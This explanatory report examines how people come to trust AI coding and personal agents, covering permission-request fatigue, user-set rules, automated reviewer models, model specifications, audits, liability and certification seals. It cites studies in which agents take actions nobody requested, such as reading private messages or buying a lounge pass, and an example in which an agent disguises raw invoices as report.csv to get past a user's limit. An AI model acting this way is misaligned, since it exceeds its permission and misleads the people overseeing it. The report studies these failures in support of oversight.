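Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But in an experiment for the company, a research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had seen 50 or more requests.

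The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who had seen 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But the result fits reports from outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do.

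Fatigue also makes it harder to infer trust from behaviour. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They found that how closely people examined an agent's work depended on time pressure as well as trust, and they warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference. Some of the rise in automatic approval among experienced Claude Code users may therefore reflect impatience with the requests.

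### How products reduce the number of requests

One response is to let people set rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

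| Who decided | Average number of requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model for some actions, the user for the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user, through rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules did worst, mainly because people rarely used them to decide in advance. For each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something, they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan assigned some people to the rules group without randomising, so the groups may have differed from the start. Some of the unrequested actions may also have been welcome, since nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight.

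Another response is to give the user more information in each permission request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and asks to send it. The recipient and file name look fine, so an ordinary request gives the user no reason to refuse.

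In one experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. People who saw an ordinary request approved 55.0% of the forbidden actions. People who also saw the original instructions, the relevant steps and their combined effect approved 24.2%. A plain log of the agent's steps reduced the figure to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from the extra information, and the benefit of organising it better is uncertain.

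The better requests took a median of 33 seconds to judge, twice as long as ordinary ones. At that rate, a hundred would take 55 minutes, so they are practical only if the agent rarely asks.

Products increasingly use a second model to decide when to ask the user for permission. In Claude Code's auto mode, this model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. Adding the testers' own judgement would have raised this to only 89.6%, because they caught six commands that the model missed. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. The coding tool Cursor has a similar feature. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that this feature blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and interrupts the user in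 about 7% of chats, but they don't report how many dangerous actions it lets through.

Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous once in every 1,000 tasks. At the testers' detection rate, a dangerous action would get through about once in 1,160 tasks, compared with about once in 9,000 at the model's rate. Automated review would then be much better protection. However, these detection rates come from the company that sells the product and were measured on clearly dangerous commands. Subtler ones may be harder to catch.

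Users also have to trust the reviewing model. *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a 2026 review comparing research proposals with commercial agents, found that the only alternative to frequent permission requests was often an automated reviewer that users had little or no control over.

### Published descriptions of intended behaviour

Developers can also try to make a system predictable by publishing how they want it to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that an earlier version set out a chain of command. OpenAI's rules came first, then instructions from the developer building on the model, then the user's. A shop using the model for customer service could therefore expect that customers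 couldn't persuade it to ignore the refund policy.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, which is the foundation, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains that more capable models need to use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI also retired much of the detailed guidance on style. Values can cover situations that no rule anticipated, but they make behaviour harder to predict and test. For example, two people are more likely to agree on whether an agent asked before spending money than on whether it showed care.

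Publishing a specification does not show that a model follows it. To test this, outside testers could write a set of situations and agree on the right behaviour in each before seeing what the model does. The set should include conflicts between values, long tasks for agents, and the same request in different words. The model should not be able to tell the tests from ordinary use. As with any track record, it would take about 600 tests without a breach to show that a model breaks a rule less than 0.5% of the time, and the testers would have to start again after a major update. Software can run that many tests far faster than any user could.

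Researchers should also test whether the specification helps people predict the model's behaviour. They could show the relevant part to half of a group, ask everyone to predict what the model will do in new situations, and compare the predictions with what it does. If those who read it predicted no better than the rest, the specification would not have made the model more predictable to them, even if the model followed it perfectly. A model that follows its specification can also still make mistakes, such as answering a tax question incorrectly.

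### Audits and certification

Users can't run such tests themselves, so they may depend on an auditor to check a company or its systems against a standard. Certification adds a public statement that the company or system passed.

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that in December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety. By the same date, the companies are to form internal safety teams and announce how they will introduce controls, including some to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

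Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor may also prefer a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have required independent audits of large developers in the version described in Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

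Even a strict audit of this kind would give users only some of the information they need. It could show that a model is unlikely to break into other systems, which matters to a business that connects an agent to its network, but it would provide little evidence about whether the agent can process invoices correctly.

### Insurance and liability

After an error, insurance pays for some of the loss, and liability lets the injured person recover it from whoever is legally responsible.

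The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would remove some of the obstacles third parties face when they sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Because a third party is normally someone other than the developer and the user, such rules might help a person whom an agent defamed, but perhaps not a user whose files it deleted. They could reassure a business that fears its agent will harm outsiders, unless those outsiders could still sue the business too.

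Who pays for an AI's errors also affects how carefully people use it. Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time and an insurer fully compensates users for errors they don't notice. A user gets 6 per task from relying on the AI unchecked, 5.6 from checking its work and 4 from working alone, so the user relies on it without checking. But the insurer pays out an average of 16 per task, which brings the combined result to −10. The insurance would therefore increase use of the AI while causing harm overall.

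The result changes if the user pays the full cost of the cover. Nobody would pay 16 per task to cover this AI. Cover for one that is right 97% of the time would cost 1.2, leaving the user with 8.5. Users could then learn something about an AI's reliability from the price that they couldn't easily find out themselves. Liability could work similarly, because a developer that has to pay for errors has a reason to prevent them, raise its price or refuse risky jobs. In either case, somebody has to estimate the error rate, which requires a long and relevant track record.

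### Have any of these schemes changed use?

Much of the case for outside checks consists of predictions. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the advocacy group Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a "competitive market of independent verifiers" will work where fixed rules won't. The British government also expects AI assurance to increase adoption. The six companies' audits can't yet provide evidence on these predictions, because the deadline for hiring the auditors has not passed.

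Survey evidence also leaves it unclear whether safeguards increase AI use. The model by Gillespie and colleagues linked confidence in safeguards to approval of AI but did not cover use. Chatbot use has grown quickly despite low confidence in AI companies, so outside assurance was not necessary for that growth.

There is somewhat more evidence for permissions. Anthropic reports that team and enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. However, these users chose auto mode and may already have been more productive. The change of default offers a better test, because individual and team plans got the new default in August 2026 while enterprise customers initially kept the old one. Anthropic could compare how the two groups' use changed over the weeks when their defaults differed, how much of the code survived review,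 and how much damage people had to repair.

An experiment could do the same for audits and compensation. A company that sells agents could divide business customers at random into three groups, show one an independent audit report, offer another compensation for errors, and give the third neither. It would then record which jobs each group handed over to the agents and whether those jobs went well.

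### Seals that raise trust but not reliability

Critics can object that a seal of approval may raise trust in a system without making it more reliable, and related evidence suggests that this worry is reasonable. Links to sources raised trust in Google's AI answers even when one of the links was bad. In Yan's experiment, people felt about equally in control under all three permission designs, although the rules blocked far fewer unrequested actions.

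In the delegation model, a user who correctly believes that an AI is right 85% of the time checks its work and gets 7.1. If a seal raises that belief to 97%, the user stops checking and gets 2.5. This can happen even if the auditor is right, because the auditor might certify only that the model doesn't break into other systems, while the user takes the seal to mean that the model's tax answers are right.

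A seal can still be informative if unreliable systems usually fail to get it. Suppose half of all systems are right 97% of the time and half are right 80% of the time, and users can't tell which is which. An audit passes 90% of the better systems and 30% of the worse ones. A certified system then has a 75% chance of being one of the better ones, and certified systems are right 92.8% of the time on average, compared with 88.5% for all systems. Users should still check the work. To justify unchecked reliance, the audit would have to pass fewer than 9% of the worse systems.

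Users therefore need to know how hard an audit is to pass, which they could judge better if auditors also published failures. The seal should also name the task and the version of the system it covers. How well limits on damage work depends less on what users believe. A $20 spending limit enforced by software protects people who trust the agent too much, and it lets people who trust it too little try it without risking more than $20.
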